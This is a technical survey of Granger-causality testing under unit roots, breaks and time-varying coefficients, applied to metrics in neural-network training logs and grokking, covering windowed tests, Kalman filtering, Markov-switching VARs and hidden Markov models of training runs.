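The strongest criticism comes from *Toda-Yamamoto Causality Test*, a page by Estima, which makes the statistics program RATS. The model of two norms above is Estima's simulation, but Estima doesn't name the series. With 500 observations, the Toda-Yamamoto test found the link only about 10 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a test of all the lags. Estima argues that the untested lag can capture the effect of the tested one, because successive values of a random walk are so similar, and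 that a procedure that leaves this lag out of the test is not a test of Granger causality.

If the researcher has chosen $m$ correctly, the true coefficients of the extra lags are zero, so the null hypothesis is the same as in the ordinary test. The extra lags do reduce power, though, and the loss depends on how fast Y responds. With one tested lag and shocks of variance 1, detecting a coefficient $b_1$ 80 percent of the time takes about $7.8/b_1^2$ rows. That is 31 rows for a coefficient of 0.5, but more than 12,000 for Estima's 0.025. The procedure therefore suits links that act within a few rows, and a negative result from a short log is only weak evidence against slower links.

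### Predictors with breaks

Bauer and Maynard (2010), in *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing*, extend the method to more kinds of predictor. They choose the number of lags of Y separately from the number $q$ of tested lags of X, and add one more lag of X:

$$Y_t = a_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j Y_{t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{q+1} b_j X_{t-j} + u_t.$$

The test covers only $b_1$ to $b_q$. Rearranging the regression makes these the coefficients on $X_{t-j} - X_{t-q-1}$. These differences cancel the level of a random walk. They also cancel the level of a series whose mean has shifted, except in the few rows just after the shift. Bauer and Maynard prove that the Wald statistic keeps its chi-squared distribution if X is stationary, has a unit root or is close to having one. They prove the same for an X with long memory, where shocks fade much more slowly than in an ordinary autoregression,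 and for an X whose mean has a fixed number of breaks. The researcher doesn't need to know which case applies or when the breaks occurred.

In their simulations, this test had a fairly reliable false-positive rate across all these cases. An error-correction method from Toda and Phillips usually had more power where its assumptions held, but it gave too many false positives for a model with a break and for some series close to a unit root. Bauer and Maynard also found severe power losses for the surplus-lag test when the only link was through cointegration, which agrees with Estima's example.

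The break must be in X, however, because an unmodelled break in Y is still a problem, as the shared-shift example shows. With one lag of Y, one tested lag of X and one extra, F falls from 24.6 to about 13, still far above the cutoff. The extra lag acts as another noisy measurement of the missing level, but the tested lag still improves the estimate. Giles recommends adding a dummy variable for the break to the equation for whichever series has the break.

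Pulses also remain a problem. For the two random walks that jump one row apart, the surplus-lag test in effect compares the changes in Y with the previous changes in X, so F is again about 24. The theory also assumes constant noise variance, and Bauer and Maynard say that without it the test would need robust standard errors.

If the link between metrics changes during the run, a model with extra lags still fits only one set of coefficients to the whole log. Kurozumi and Dashtseren (2011), in *Statistical Inference in Possibly Integrated/Cointegrated Vector Autoregressions*, use a related lag-augmented method to test for several structural changes in a VAR, whether or not its series are stationary. A researcher could use this test before pooling the stages of a run whose metrics might have unit roots.

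## Windowed and time-varying autoregressions

Multiplying a VAR's lagged values by the learning rate and adding these products as terms lets its coefficients change during a run, but only as the learning rate changes. To allow for other changes, a researcher can repeat the Granger test on short stretches of the log, test whether X helps to predict Y at any time in the run, or fit a VAR whose coefficients move a little at every row. All three methods leave less data to estimate each coefficient, which is a serious problem in a log of 200 rows.

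### Forward, rolling and recursive-evolving windows

*Change Detection and the Causal Impact of the Yield Curve* (Shi, Phillips and Hurn, 2018) compares three ways of choosing the stretches. Each computes a Wald statistic from windows that end at a given row, then moves the end forward by one row. The table compares them for a log of 200 usable rows and a minimum estimation window of 40 rows.

| Version | Windows that end at row 100 | Regressions for the whole log |
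|---|---|---|
| Forward | Rows 1 to 100 | 161 |
| Rolling | Rows 61 to 100 | 161 |
| Recursive-evolving | All 61 windows from rows 1–100 to rows 61–100 | 13,041 |

For each end row, the recursive-evolving version tries different starting rows and keeps only the largest statistic, where the link looks strongest. It can therefore drop rows from before the link began and still use a long window if the link has lasted. Shi and colleagues adapted it from a method for detecting financial bubbles.

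Windows can reveal a link that a test on the whole log misses. In the earlier example, the link's sign reverses halfway through the log. Apart from the contribution of chance, a rolling test with 40-row windows and one lag gives an F of about 9 in every window that lies within one half, and about zero in the window centred on the reversal.  F then rises again as the windows move into the second half.

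Shi and colleagues date the start of a link at the first row where the statistic exceeds its cutoff, and the end at the first later row where it drops back below it. These dates are late because a window must contain enough rows with the link before the statistic rises.

### What 161 tests cost

An estimation window of 40 rows with two lags leaves 35 degrees of freedom, since the full regression has five coefficients. Even if X does not help predict Y and every assumption holds, each of the 161 rolling tests has a 5 percent chance of rejecting, so each log produces about eight false rejections on average.

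False rejections come in clusters because neighbouring windows share 39 of their 40 rows. Roughly half of such logs have no false rejections, and the other half have about 16 on average. On a plot, a run of 16 significant windows looks like a phase of training in which X influenced Y. The length of the run is not evidence against chance, since one unusual group of rows can affect up to 40 windows.

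The usual 5 percent cutoff for F with 2 and 35 degrees of freedom is 3.27. The cutoff has to be about 7.7 to keep the chance of any false rejection in the whole log at 5 percent. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, would raise it to 10.3. That cutoff is stricter than necessary because the correction ignores the overlap between windows.

The higher cutoff makes weak links hard to find. Suppose X and the noise both have variance 1 and X acts through one of the two lags. If the link lasts for all 200 rows, a single test on them has an 80 percent chance of detecting a coefficient of about 0.22. If the link lasts for only 40 rows, the coefficient must be about 0.5 for a single test on those rows to have the same chance of detecting it, or about 0.75 if the test uses the cutoff of 7.7.

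Choosing a few separate windows in advance lowers the threshold for significance. The log has room for five non-overlapping windows of 40 rows, and testing each at the 1 percent level requires an F statistic of only 5.3. A researcher could place these windows between the marked events of the schedule, such as the start of decay.

### Bootstrap cutoffs

Shi and colleagues get their cutoffs from a bootstrap, which simulates many artificial logs without a link. Baum, Hurn and Otero (2022), in *Testing for time-varying Granger causality*, provide a program for the statistics package Stata and describe five steps:

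1. Fit a VAR to the whole log with X's coefficients in the equation for Y fixed at zero, and keep the residuals.
2. Generate an artificial log from the fitted coefficients, using residuals drawn at random with replacement.
3. Run the windowed test on the artificial log and record the largest statistic.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for example 499.
5. Use the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima as the 5 percent cutoff.

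The cutoff depends on how many end rows the artificial log covers. The program's default of 12 limits the chance of a false detection to 5 percent over any 12 rows, but a log with 161 end rows contains about 13 such stretches. The program also uses this cutoff to judge the largest statistic in the whole sample, for which the default is too lenient. For a training log, the setting should match the number of end rows tested, here 161.

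When the series may be integrated, the program applies the Toda-Yamamoto procedure to each window, with one extra lag by default. With two tested lags and one extra, a 40-row window has 33 degrees of freedom left. The extra lag also helps with series that are persistent but not integrated. In simulations by Shi and colleagues with carry-overs of 0.5 for Y and 0.8 for X, the rolling test gave false results in 10 percent of samples and the recursive-evolving test in 12 percent. One extra lag brought both rates close to 5 percent.

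The bootstrap generates artificial logs with constant coefficients and no jumps, so a high statistic in the real log might come from a change in Y's level or in Y's dependence on its own past, rather than from X. It also draws residuals at random, which scatters those from the noisy early rows of a training run throughout the artificial log.

Shi and colleagues offer a robust Wald statistic for volatility that fluctuates around a constant long-run variance. Its false-positive rate was between 3 and 6 percent in their simulations. Their theory doesn't cover a lasting fall in variance, such as one caused by a lower learning rate. A wild bootstrap suits that case better because it keeps each residual in its own row and multiplies it by a random number, often just a random sign, so the artificial log has the same noisy and quiet stretches as the original. *A Nonparametric Test for Instantaneous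 Causality with Time Varying Variances* uses a wild bootstrap to test for links within the same row, and a researcher could adapt the idea to lagged links.

### How often the windows find a link

Shi and colleagues simulated a link from X to Y that began halfway through the sample and lasted for a fifth of it. The minimum window was 24 percent of the sample, and the model had one lag. The table shows how often each version found the link.

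| Sample length | Coefficient | Forward | Rolling | Recursive-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 29% | 49% | 53% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 45% | 67% | 81% |
| 300 | 0.5 | 60% | 74% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 48% | 79% | 81% |

The figures for 200 rows look better than the calculation above suggests because X was persistent in these simulations and had about 2.8 times the variance of the noise. A coefficient of 0.5 was therefore as easy to detect as one of about 0.83 on an X with variance 1. The simulated series also had no trends, level shifts or changes in variance, so training logs are harder to test.

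The forward version does worst because its windows always include rows from before the link began. With 100 rows and a coefficient of 0.8, it detected 61 percent of links that began 30 percent of the way through the sample, but only 38 percent of those that began 70 percent of the way through. The rolling version detected about 80 percent in both cases. A forward window is therefore a poor choice for studying the final decay of the learning rate.

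The choice of window also matters in real data. Baum and colleagues tested 732 months of US data with windows of at least 72 months. For the link from industrial production to the oil price, the largest forward statistic was 4.3, well below its cutoff of 7.9. The largest rolling statistic was 25.6, above its cutoff of 8.6, and the largest recursive-evolving statistic was 30.3, above its cutoff of 9.3. They attribute the disagreement to the forward version being insensitive to changes late in the sample. Baum, Hurn and Otero (2025) used the same recursive methods in *The dynamics of U.S. industrial production* to study links in the other direction, from three economic variables to industrial production, and found them strongest in the latter part of the sample.

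### Slow drift and the choice of window

Windowed tests assume that the series is almost stationary within each window, even if it changes over the whole log. The statistician Rainer Dahlhaus made this idea precise in the 1990s with the theory of locally stationary processes. A simple example is

$$y_t = \phi(t/T)\,y_{t-1} + \sigma(t/T)\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\phi$ and $\sigma$ are smooth functions of the fraction of the log completed, $t/T$. If these functions change little over 40 rows, a regression on those rows estimates something close to their current values.

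The best length for the estimation window balances two errors. Suppose the coefficient of X changes steadily by $\delta$ per row. A window of $n$ rows estimates its average value over the window, which is out of date by about $\delta n/2$. The variance of the estimate is about $1/n$ when X and the noise have equal variance. The total squared error is therefore

$$\frac{\delta^2n^2}{4} + \frac1n,$$

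and it is smallest when $n = (2/\delta^2)^{1/3}$.

| Change in the coefficient over 200 rows | Best window |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 43 rows |
| 0.5 | 68 rows |
| 0.1 | 200 rows |

A window of 40 rows makes sense only if the coefficient changes a great deal during the run. For a change of 0.1, the noise added by splitting the log outweighs the reduction in bias. A researcher doesn't know the size of the change, $\delta$, but can choose two or three window lengths in advance and report the results for all of them.

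Results can depend on the window length. *Key Macroeconomic Variables under Exchange Rate Volatility* (Tümtürk, 2023) applied forward and rolling tests to about 20 years of monthly Turkish data. The evidence that exchange-rate volatility predicts economic output was relatively strong only with a shorter minimum window, while the link to inflation lasted longer at every window length. In simulations by Shi and colleagues with 100 rows and a coefficient of 0.5, lengthening the rolling window from 18 to 24 rows raised the test's detection rate from 38 to 49 percent. A 36-row window raised it only to 51 percent, because the link lasted just 20 rows and the additional rows fell outside that period.

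A cosine schedule is smooth, but it can still change the learning rate substantially within one window. If the decay covers the whole log, the learning rate falls from 65 to 35 percent of its peak during the middle 40 rows, and from about 10 percent to almost nothing during the last 40. In the one-parameter model, the variance of the shocks depends on the square of the learning rate, so the last window is far from stationary. Shorter windows at the end of the run would help, but the run would have to be logged more often to give them enough rows.

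Warmup also needs more rows. If it lasts for 2 percent of the run, it supplies only four of the 200 rows, too few to fit a regression with five coefficients. Logging every 50 steps would provide 40 rows for a warmup of 2,000 optimizer steps. The learning rate would still rise a hundredfold within that window, so a model with the learning rate as a regressor suits warmup better than a windowed test. Denser logging also changes what the coefficients mean, because two lags then cover 100 steps instead of 1,000. To compare warmup with later training, a researcher has to use the same spacing for both.

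The survey by Gong and colleagues uses the term "window causal graph", where "window" means the range of lags shown in the graph, not the estimation window. The method assumes that the causal structure stays the same throughout the series.

### A jump inside a window

A level shift within a window causes the same problem as in the whole-log test. In the shared-shift example, where the two metrics are unrelated, 39 windows of 40 rows each contain both levels. With one lag, F in the window centred on the shift is about 5 (about 4 from the shift and 1 from chance), which is above the usual cutoff of 4.11. F is close to 1 before and after, so on the plot the metrics appear to start influencing each other at the shift and stop soon afterwards. A cutoff for the maximum F over all windows would usually prevent this false result.

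It wouldn't prevent a false result from larger pulses. Take the two differenced random walks described earlier, in which X has a pulse of size 10 and Y has one in the next row. In a window of 40 rows with one lag, the squares of each series add up to about 140, and the aligned pulses contribute 100 to the products of $X_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$. So

$$F = \frac{100^2/140}{(140 - 100^2/140)/37} \approx 38.$$

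Every window that includes the pair of pulses gives a similar result, so one row of data produces 40 consecutive rejections. F is also higher in these windows than the 24.6 for the whole log, because a short window has fewer ordinary rows to dilute the pulses. Basic robust standard errors reduce the t statistic only from about 6.2 to 3.4, while the stricter HC3 errors reduce it to 1.0.

A grokking jump can have the same effect if it takes only a few rows. The windowed test then seems to find a causal link specific to grokking, even though the two metrics only jumped at about the same time. Plotting the test statistic against the window's last row can reveal this. A real link that starts and stops tends to produce a gradual rise and fall, whereas a single influential row produces a sharp-edged plateau exactly as wide as the window. Repeating the test with a 60-row window should widen the plateau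 to 60 rows.

### Testing for a link at any date

*Vector autoregressive-based Granger causality test in the presence of instabilities* (Rossi and Wang, 2019) reviews tests that use the whole log and don't require a window. Barbara Rossi developed them in 2005. The null hypothesis is that X never has predictive power, so all its coefficients are zero throughout the run. A rejection can come from a constant link, a changing one, or one that exists for only part of the run.

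Rossi and Wang show why this is useful with a link whose coefficient is 2/3 in the first third of the sample and −1/3 afterwards. The average is $\frac13\cdot\frac23 - \frac23\cdot\frac13 = 0$, so the ordinary test cannot find the link however long the sample is. A test for structural breaks would find a change here, but it would miss a link that stays constant. The joint test combines the two. For a possible break date $\tau$, let $\hat\beta_1$ and $\hat\beta_2$ be the estimated coefficients before and after it. The test then checks whether both of these quantities are zero:

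$$\frac{\tau}{T}\hat\beta_1 + \left(1-\frac{\tau}{T}\right)\hat\beta_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2.$$

The first is the average effect, which the ordinary test measures, and the second is the change. The joint test combines them in a Wald statistic $W_\tau$. In this example, with 200 rows, the correct break date, and a variance of 1 for both X and the noise, $W_\tau$ averages about 47, so the joint test would almost always detect the link.

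The researcher usually doesn't know the date and calculates $W_\tau$ for every date except those in the first and last 15 percent of the sample. For 200 rows, that leaves dates from about row 30 to row 170. Three statistics summarize the results:

$$\text{QLR}^* = \max_\tau W_\tau, \qquad \text{MeanW}^* = \operatorname{mean}_\tau W_\tau, \qquad \text{ExpW}^* = \ln\operatorname{mean}_\tau e^{W_\tau/2}.$$

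MeanW* is best for small departures from the null hypothesis, and ExpW* for larger ones. A fourth statistic, Nyblom*, is for coefficients that drift as a random walk instead of changing once. Each statistic has its own table of critical values, which account for the search over dates.

Rossi and Wang applied the tests to 168 quarters of US data. The p-values show both a gain and a loss of power:

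| Test | Interest rate to inflation | Unemployment to inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Granger test | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| ExpW* | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| MeanW* | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Nyblom* | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| QLR* | below 0.005 | 0.07 |

Rossi and Wang conclude that the interest rate predicted inflation only some of the time, which is why the ordinary test missed it. For unemployment, the joint tests give weaker evidence than the ordinary test. This is expected if the link was fairly constant, because the joint tests also test for changes that aren't there. The four statistics lead to different conclusions about the interest rate, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

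The same program can test predictions several rows ahead, which could be useful for early warning of grokking. The errors are autocorrelated because the predictions overlap, so the program adjusts the standard errors.

These tests are robust to changes in X's coefficients but not to every kind of instability. They also reject in the shared-shift example because the joint statistic includes X's average effect. The regression therefore still needs a dummy variable for the shift. The limits on the break date make the tests insensitive to a link that appears only during a short warmup or at the very end of the run.

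### Coefficients that follow a random walk

The last method treats the coefficients themselves as time series. Let $\mathbf{z}_t$ contain a 1 for the intercept and the lagged values of both metrics, and let $\boldsymbol\beta_t$ contain the coefficients at row $t$ in the equation for Y:

$$Y_t = \mathbf{z}_t^\top\boldsymbol\beta_t + u_t, \qquad \boldsymbol\beta_t = \boldsymbol\beta_{t-1} + \mathbf{w}_t.$$

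The noise $u_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the changes $\mathbf{w}_t$ have covariance matrix $Q$. The Kalman filter estimates the coefficients one row at a time. It keeps an estimate $\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}$ and a matrix $P$ that measures its uncertainty, and it updates them in three steps:

1. Add $Q$ to $P$, because the coefficients may have changed since the last row.
2. Predict $Y_t$ from the old coefficients and calculate the error, $e_t = Y_t - \mathbf{z}_t^\top\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}_{t-1}$.
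3. Calculate the gain, $\mathbf{k}_t = P\mathbf{z}_t/(\mathbf{z}_t^\top P\mathbf{z}_t + \sigma^2)$, move the estimate by $\mathbf{k}_te_t$, and reduce $P$ by $\mathbf{k}_t\mathbf{z}_t^\top P$.

If $Q$ is zero, the coefficients never change and the filter gives much the same estimates as a forward window. A larger $Q$ makes the weight of old rows shrink faster. For example, if a single coefficient changes at each row by a random amount with standard deviation 0.05, the noise has variance 1, and $X^2$ is close to 1, the gain settles at about 0.049. Each update then reduces the weight of earlier rows by about 5 percent, and the estimate is as noisy as one from a rolling window of 40 rows. The filter reduces a row's influence gradually, whereas a rolling window gives the row full influence until it drops out, but the filter doesn't add information.

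Choosing $Q$ is therefore much like choosing a window length, but with many more numbers to set. A VAR with two metrics and two lags has ten coefficients, including intercepts, so the covariance matrix $Q$ has 55 distinct entries. With 200 rows, a researcher has to restrict $Q$, usually by making it diagonal or by using Bayesian priors that favour slow change. Geraci and Gnabo used Bayesian estimation of a VAR with time-varying coefficients to map links between US financial institutions over two decades. They chose it because it lets connections change gradually, and they criticize the classical approach for producing sudden changes that are often unjustified.

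To test for Granger causality in this model, the researcher compares it with one in which X's coefficients are zero at every row. Looking for rows where the estimated coefficient seems different from zero isn't enough, because that again means searching over many dates. Nyblom* tests for the same kind of drifting coefficients without needing an estimate of $Q$.

The noise variance may also need to vary over time. In the single-coefficient example, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.16 when the true coefficient is constant. If the noise in Y is ten times as large as the model assumes, as it might be early in training, the filter reacts too strongly to each error and the standard deviation rises to 1.6. These fluctuations could look like a strong, rapidly changing link. Many versions of the model therefore let the logarithm of the noise variance follow a random walk too.

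A random walk with small steps describes slow drift well but spreads a sudden jump over many rows. If the coefficient in the example jumps from 0 to 0.5, the filter takes 14 rows to cover half of the change and 46 rows to cover 90 percent, which is 9,200 optimizer steps at one row every 200 steps. A larger $Q$ would make the filter respond faster but make the estimates noisier for the rest of the log.

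Many programs also provide smoothed estimates, which use later rows as well as earlier ones. These are less noisy but start to change before the jump. Ten rows before the jump, the smoothed coefficient has already covered about 30 percent of the change. In a study of grokking, this could look like a link that strengthens before the jump. A centred average makes accuracy seem to rise early for the same reason. Filtered estimates don't have this problem, so they are safer for claims about what came first.

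## Regime-switching and change-point models

A VAR whose coefficients drift slowly takes many rows to adjust to a sudden change. A Markov-switching VAR instead has a few sets of coefficients and lets the series jump from one set to another. Economists use it for series that alternate between states such as growth and recession. Grokking usually happens only once in a run, which is the main obstacle to using the model on training logs.

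### The Markov-switching VAR

The economist James Hamilton introduced this class of models in 1989. At each row the process is in one of $M$ hidden states, $s_t$, and each state has its own intercepts, coefficients and noise:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \boldsymbol\mu_{s_t} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} A^{(k)}_{s_t}\,\mathbf{y}_{t-k} + \boldsymbol\varepsilon_t, \qquad \boldsymbol\varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \Sigma_{s_t}).$$

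The transition matrix $P$ contains the probabilities of moving between states, $p_{ij} = \Pr(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i)$. With two metrics and two lags, each state has 13 parameters: two intercepts, eight coefficients and three for the noise covariance. A model with three states has 45 parameters, including six free transition probabilities, but a log of 200 rows provides only 400 readings of the two metrics to estimate them.

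Since nobody observes the states, researchers often estimate the model by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current parameters and the whole log to calculate the probability that each row belongs to each state.
2. Fit one VAR per state, weighting the rows by these probabilities. Set $p_{ij}$ to the expected number of moves from $i$ to $j$, divided by the expected number of moves out of $i$ to any state, including $i$ itself.

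The procedure can stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, so trying several starting points helps. A state can also fit a handful of rows exactly, in which case its noise variance shrinks towards zero and the likelihood goes to infinity. With two lags, any five rows are enough for this.

Bayesian estimation can avoid the problem by using priors that keep the variances away from zero. In *Granger causality and regime inference in Bayesian Markov-Switching VARs*, Droumaguet, Warne and Woźniak (2015) start from expectation-maximization estimates, then repeatedly draw the state sequence, the transition probabilities, the noise parameters and the coefficients, each conditional on the latest values of the others. They also provide R code.

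### Two ways for X to predict Y

If the states were known, X could help to predict Y only through its coefficients in Y's equation. When they are hidden, the forecast is an average over the possible next states:

$$E[Y_{t+1}\mid\text{past}] = \sum_{j} E[Y_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}=j,\ \text{past}]\;\Pr(s_{t+1}=j\mid\text{past}).$$

Past values of X can therefore also improve a forecast by helping to predict the next state. *Markov switching causality and the money-output relationship* (Ravn, Sola and Psaradakis, 2005) considers only the coefficients. It tries to explain why tests of whether money predicts economic output gave different results in different periods. Its model has four states, in which money and output each help to predict the other, only money helps to predict output, only output helps to predict money, or neither helps to predict the other. Droumaguet and colleagues object that this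 approach ignores the information the variables contain about the states.

According to *Bayesian Testing of Granger Causality in Markov-Switching VARs*, Anders Warne derived the conditions for Granger noncausality under the full definition in 2000. In a model with two persistent states, X fails to Granger-cause Y only if X's coefficients in Y's equation are zero in both states. Also, either Y's own intercept and coefficients must be the same in both states, or X's whole equation must be the same in both states and its noise must be uncorrelated with Y's.

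The shared-shift example violates these conditions if the level can switch back and forth, since both metrics change with the state. With levels of −1 and +1 and unit-variance noise, each reading of Y adds an average of 2 to the log-odds of the correct state. A reading of X adds another 2, so a switch can be detected about twice as fast from both metrics as from Y alone. X is therefore a Granger cause of Y under the full definition, although neither metric influences the other.

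Almost any two metrics that change at grokking would meet the full definition in the same way, so a researcher who wants to know whether the metrics interact should test only the coefficients within each state. Both kinds of prediction matter for an early warning.

The distinction affected the results on US money and income. Droumaguet and colleagues used 646 months of data, with industrial production standing in for income. In an ordinary VAR, the odds were more than $10^{11}$ to 1 that money does not help predict income. In a model with three states, the odds were about 6,000 to 1 that it does. The evidence that money helps predict the states was much stronger, at about $10^{17}$ to 1. Volatility may explain part of this. One state had at least 2.5 times as much noise in both series as any other, so erratic money growth would be a sign of that state.

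### Hidden Markov models of training

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model to compare training runs with different random seeds. Each hidden state has a mean and covariance for the metrics, but the model includes no lagged values. It is therefore a Markov-switching VAR with lag order $m = 0$, and it cannot test whether one metric's past predicts another within a state. The paper suggests trying an autoregressive version in future work.

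The model uses 14 metrics of the weights and biases, including their norms, means and variances and the singular values of the weight matrices. Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on each of four tasks: modular addition, finding the 3 relevant bits in a string of 40, and image classification on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Networks grok in the first two. They also fitted the model to five existing runs of the language model BERT. To choose the number of states, they held out a fifth of the runs and minimized the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). This gave five states for CIFAR-100 and six for the other three tasks.

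In modular addition, the first state covered both initialization and memorization. The networks that generalized fastest went straight from there to the low-loss state, while the slower ones passed through one or two other states first. The weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct path, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 at the start of the slower paths. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge later. After they added layer normalization and used smaller batches, networks converged about 30 times faster and all followed the same path.

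The time spent in each state predicted convergence time in modular addition with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Some of this fit may be automatic, because in runs of equal length, a network that converges late has less time left for the final state. Hu and colleagues say that the regression is not a forecast.

A hidden Markov model can also divide a smooth trend into states. For a noiseless straight line of 200 rows, BIC selects five states of 40 rows each if the transition matrix is unrestricted. All 40 CIFAR-100 runs went through the same sequence of states, and the weight norms rose at every transition, so those states may be segments of a trend rather than distinct regimes.

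*PolyPythias* (2025) applies the method to Pythia language models of five sizes, with five states for each. Nearly all runs passed through the states in the same order and, within each size, at similar steps. For the 160-million-parameter model, the first transition came at step 2,000 in every seed, about when warmup ended. The states may therefore partly reflect the learning-rate schedule, which all the seeds shared.

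Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters deviated from the usual path long before their accuracy suffered. They left one state early, never made the usual transition to the next, and later returned to an earlier state. For this model size, the time spent in each state predicted final accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.99, though four free predictors fitted to ten runs would give an average $R^2$ of 0.44 by chance. The prediction also needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it came too late to serve as an early warning.

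In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used the same approach to study the order of the training data. They trained Pythia models on the same text in random order and sorted by each of three linguistic scores, such as word frequency. One five-state model, fitted jointly to the runs with 14 million parameters, gave the same sequence of states for all four orders, and only the time spent in each state differed. But a model with five states has little room for a phase that occurs under only one order. Runs can also share the same coarse sequence of states and still differ in important ways. In random order, the smaller models showed a sharp late change in the singular values of their output layer, which the sorted orders avoided.

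### Regimes that occur only once

Economic regimes recur. In the money and income data, the volatile state was likely in 1959, the early 1980s, the year from August 2008 and the months after July 2011. In a training run, memorization and generalization usually occur once each, in that order. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes three phases in five runs of a small transformer. Memorization took about 200 steps, the entropy of the network's representation then declined until grokking at step 14,260 on average, and generalization followed. With measurements every 100 steps, memorization yields only two or three rows, too few to fit any VAR.

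One run with one switch also provides very little information about the transition probabilities. If the switch comes after 100 rows, the best estimate of its probability is 0.01 per row. The 95 percent interval is 0.00025 to 0.037, which corresponds to an average wait of 27 to almost 4,000 rows.

The probability of returning from generalization to memorization is even less certain, because the log contains no return. Droumaguet and colleagues assume that every state can recur. Their prior gives a weight of 10 to staying in a state and 1 to moving to each other state. Combined with 100 rows of generalization, this prior implies a return about once every 110 rows. Their algorithm also requires every state to appear in every draw, and it broke down for many four-state models because one state occurred too rarely.

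A constant probability of switching also fits grokking times poorly. In the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, grokking began between steps 6,500 and 21,000. If the probability were constant and the average wait were 21,000 steps, about 27 percent of networks would grok before step 6,500, but none did. A hidden semi-Markov model would be more suitable because it lets the probability depend on how long the network has been in a state.

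The learning rate may also affect how soon a run switches regimes. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats grokking as a random escape from a state that traps the network. In its simplified model, the logarithm of the average escape time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If real training followed this relation, halving the learning rate at a fixed batch size would square the escape time, so a constant transition matrix would be wrong for a run whose learning rate changes.

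| Approach | Regimes that occur once | Evidence about X and Y | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov-switching VAR | Poor fit | Coefficients and state prediction | Needs repeated switches |
| Left-to-right model | Good fit | Mostly coefficients within states | Assumes a fixed order |
| Change-point VAR | Good fit | Coefficients within segments | Few rows per segment |
| Pooling over seeds | Good fit with either model above | Coefficients and state prediction | Assumes that runs share parameters |
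| Regime-aware causal discovery | Depends on the method | A causal graph for each regime | Strong assumptions |

### Left-to-right models and change points

A left-to-right model allows a state only to continue or to give way to the next. With three states, its transition matrix is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} p & 1-p & 0 \\ 0 & q & 1-q \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The model does not have to estimate the probability of returning to an earlier state. The probabilities $p$ and $q$ are still uncertain, but they have little effect on the coefficients if the data clearly show where each state begins. A strict order of states would be wrong for the modular-addition networks that skipped states, but the transition matrix can also allow forward jumps.

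A change-point VAR splits the log at one or more estimated dates and fits a separate VAR to each segment, with no transition probabilities. A Granger test can then be run on each segment. *Granger Causality in the Presence of Structural Changes* uses a Bayesian method to find the breaks and applies it to Canadian money and output. The break-date tests described earlier can also find the breaks.

Both models locate a change in level more precisely than a change in the link between two metrics. If Y's level shifts by two standard deviations of its noise, each row on the wrong side of the estimated date lowers the expected log-likelihood by 2. If the coefficient of a unit-variance X changes from 0.5 to −0.5, each such row lowers it by only 0.5. The estimated date of the coefficient change would have to be six rows off, or 1,200 steps in a log with a row every 200, before the true date was favoured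 by 20 to 1. When a log contains both kinds of change, the segments will tend to follow the shifts in level.

Detecting a change while training continues is harder, because the detector can't use later data. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tests three standard change-point detectors on signals from self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data. The detectors include CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the expected level until the total crosses a threshold. The networks' representations got worse at known times. Even the best combinations of signal and detector, chosen after the results were known, raised an alarm within ten epochs in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

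Fitting each segment separately avoids the false link that a shared shift can create but, like a dummy for the whole rise, it leaves out the jump itself. If test accuracy takes 13 rows to rise, those rows fit neither the segment before nor the one after, and they are barely enough for a segment of their own. A test on the earlier segment can show whether two metrics are linked during the plateau, although accuracy hardly varies there. The test cannot show whether either metric predicts the jump.

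### Pooling over seeds

Several runs provide several switches from which to estimate the switching probability. The table shows the 95 percent interval for this probability, as a multiple of its estimate, assuming each run switches once and the probability is constant.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 0.71 | 1.3 |

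If no returns occurred in forty runs with 100 rows of generalization each, the upper bound on the probability of a return would also be about 0.00075 per row. With enough runs, a researcher could model the time of grokking directly instead of estimating a transition matrix.

Pooling runs assumes that they share coefficients and that each metric means the same thing in every run. The activation of a single hidden unit is a poor choice of metric because the unit with the same number can have a different role in each network. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating their residual from the network's outputs, which do not depend on how its hidden units are numbered.

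Scaling the metrics can also leak information from the future. Hu and colleagues standardize each metric within each run, using the mean and standard deviation of up to the first 1,000 checkpoints. This doesn't change F in a Granger test on one run, but in a pooled model it makes the scaled value of an early row depend on how far the metric moves later in that run. An early-warning study should compute the scaling only from past rows or from separate training runs.

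### Causal discovery with unknown regimes

Some causal discovery methods infer a graph of causes from data and look for regimes at the same time. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) describes two earlier methods of this kind. One of them, Regime-PCMCI, fits a model to find the regimes and a graph for each. It assumes no hidden common causes and no effects within the same row. Training logs break both assumptions, since they omit most of the network's internal state and often have hundreds of optimizer steps between rows.

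The second method, CD-NOD, tests which causal mechanisms change over time and uses those changes to infer the direction of causal links. If X causes Y, for example, the process behind X can change while Y's response to X stays the same. This reasoning requires mechanisms to change independently, but a learning-rate cut can change many of them at once.

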